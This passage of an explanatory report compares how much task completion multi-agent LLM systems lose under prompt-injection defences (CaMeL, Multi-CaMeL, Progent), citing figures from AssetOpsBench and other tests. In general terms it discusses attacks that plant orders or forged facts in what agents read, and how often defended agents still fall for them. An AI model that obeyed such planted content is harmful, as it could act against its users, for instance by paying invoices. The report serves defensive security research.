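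Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They used 112 tasks and the same five models as in their attack tests:

| Protection | Average loss of completed tasks, five models | Average loss, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 24.8 points | about 14 points |

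Most of the cost therefore comes from separating planning and data within each agent. Protecting the handovers as well adds little to that cost, especially with the two strongest models.

Stronger models probably lose less because they foresee more of what can go wrong. In one published run, Claude Fable 5 had to identify which sensors on a cooling machine could reveal an overheating compressor. Its program asked one sub-agent for a list of sensors and passed the list to another. If the second sub-agent returned an error, the program would ask it again without the list. Fable 5 wrote this fallback before it saw any results, so the system kept some of its ability to recover without using the results to write new instructions.

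Most of the failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result. In other runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The orchestrator's program continued with the wrong data because its planning model never processed the answer. The separation thus removed a check that an ordinary orchestrator could have made.

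The smaller losses also came without complete protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about how data may be used, so their results show how much performance is lost by stopping planted orders. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, a single agent with CaMeL and no such rules still fell for a quarter of the forged facts. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the difference between losing 14 points and losing 50 can't be attributed to the rules alone. But a developer who needs protection from forged facts should expect to lose more than 14 points.

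Some lighter defences offer a better trade-off between security and task completion. In the same tests, agents with Progent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks and those with random labels 83.3%. Progent lowered task completion by about 5 percentage points and attack success by about 27. Moving from Progent to strict CaMeL would lower task completion by another 45 points and attack success by the remaining 22. That further loss is hard to justify for a system that summarises public web pages, but if a system can pay invoices, a single successful attack may do more harm than many unfinished tasks.

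A company can also apply different limits to different jobs. A planner can list the steps of the quote comparison in advance, so that job should lose little under a fixed plan. An open-ended search for new suppliers depends on what the assistant finds on each page, so the assistant could be allowed to change its plan as it works if it had no permission to send mail, run programs or read private records.
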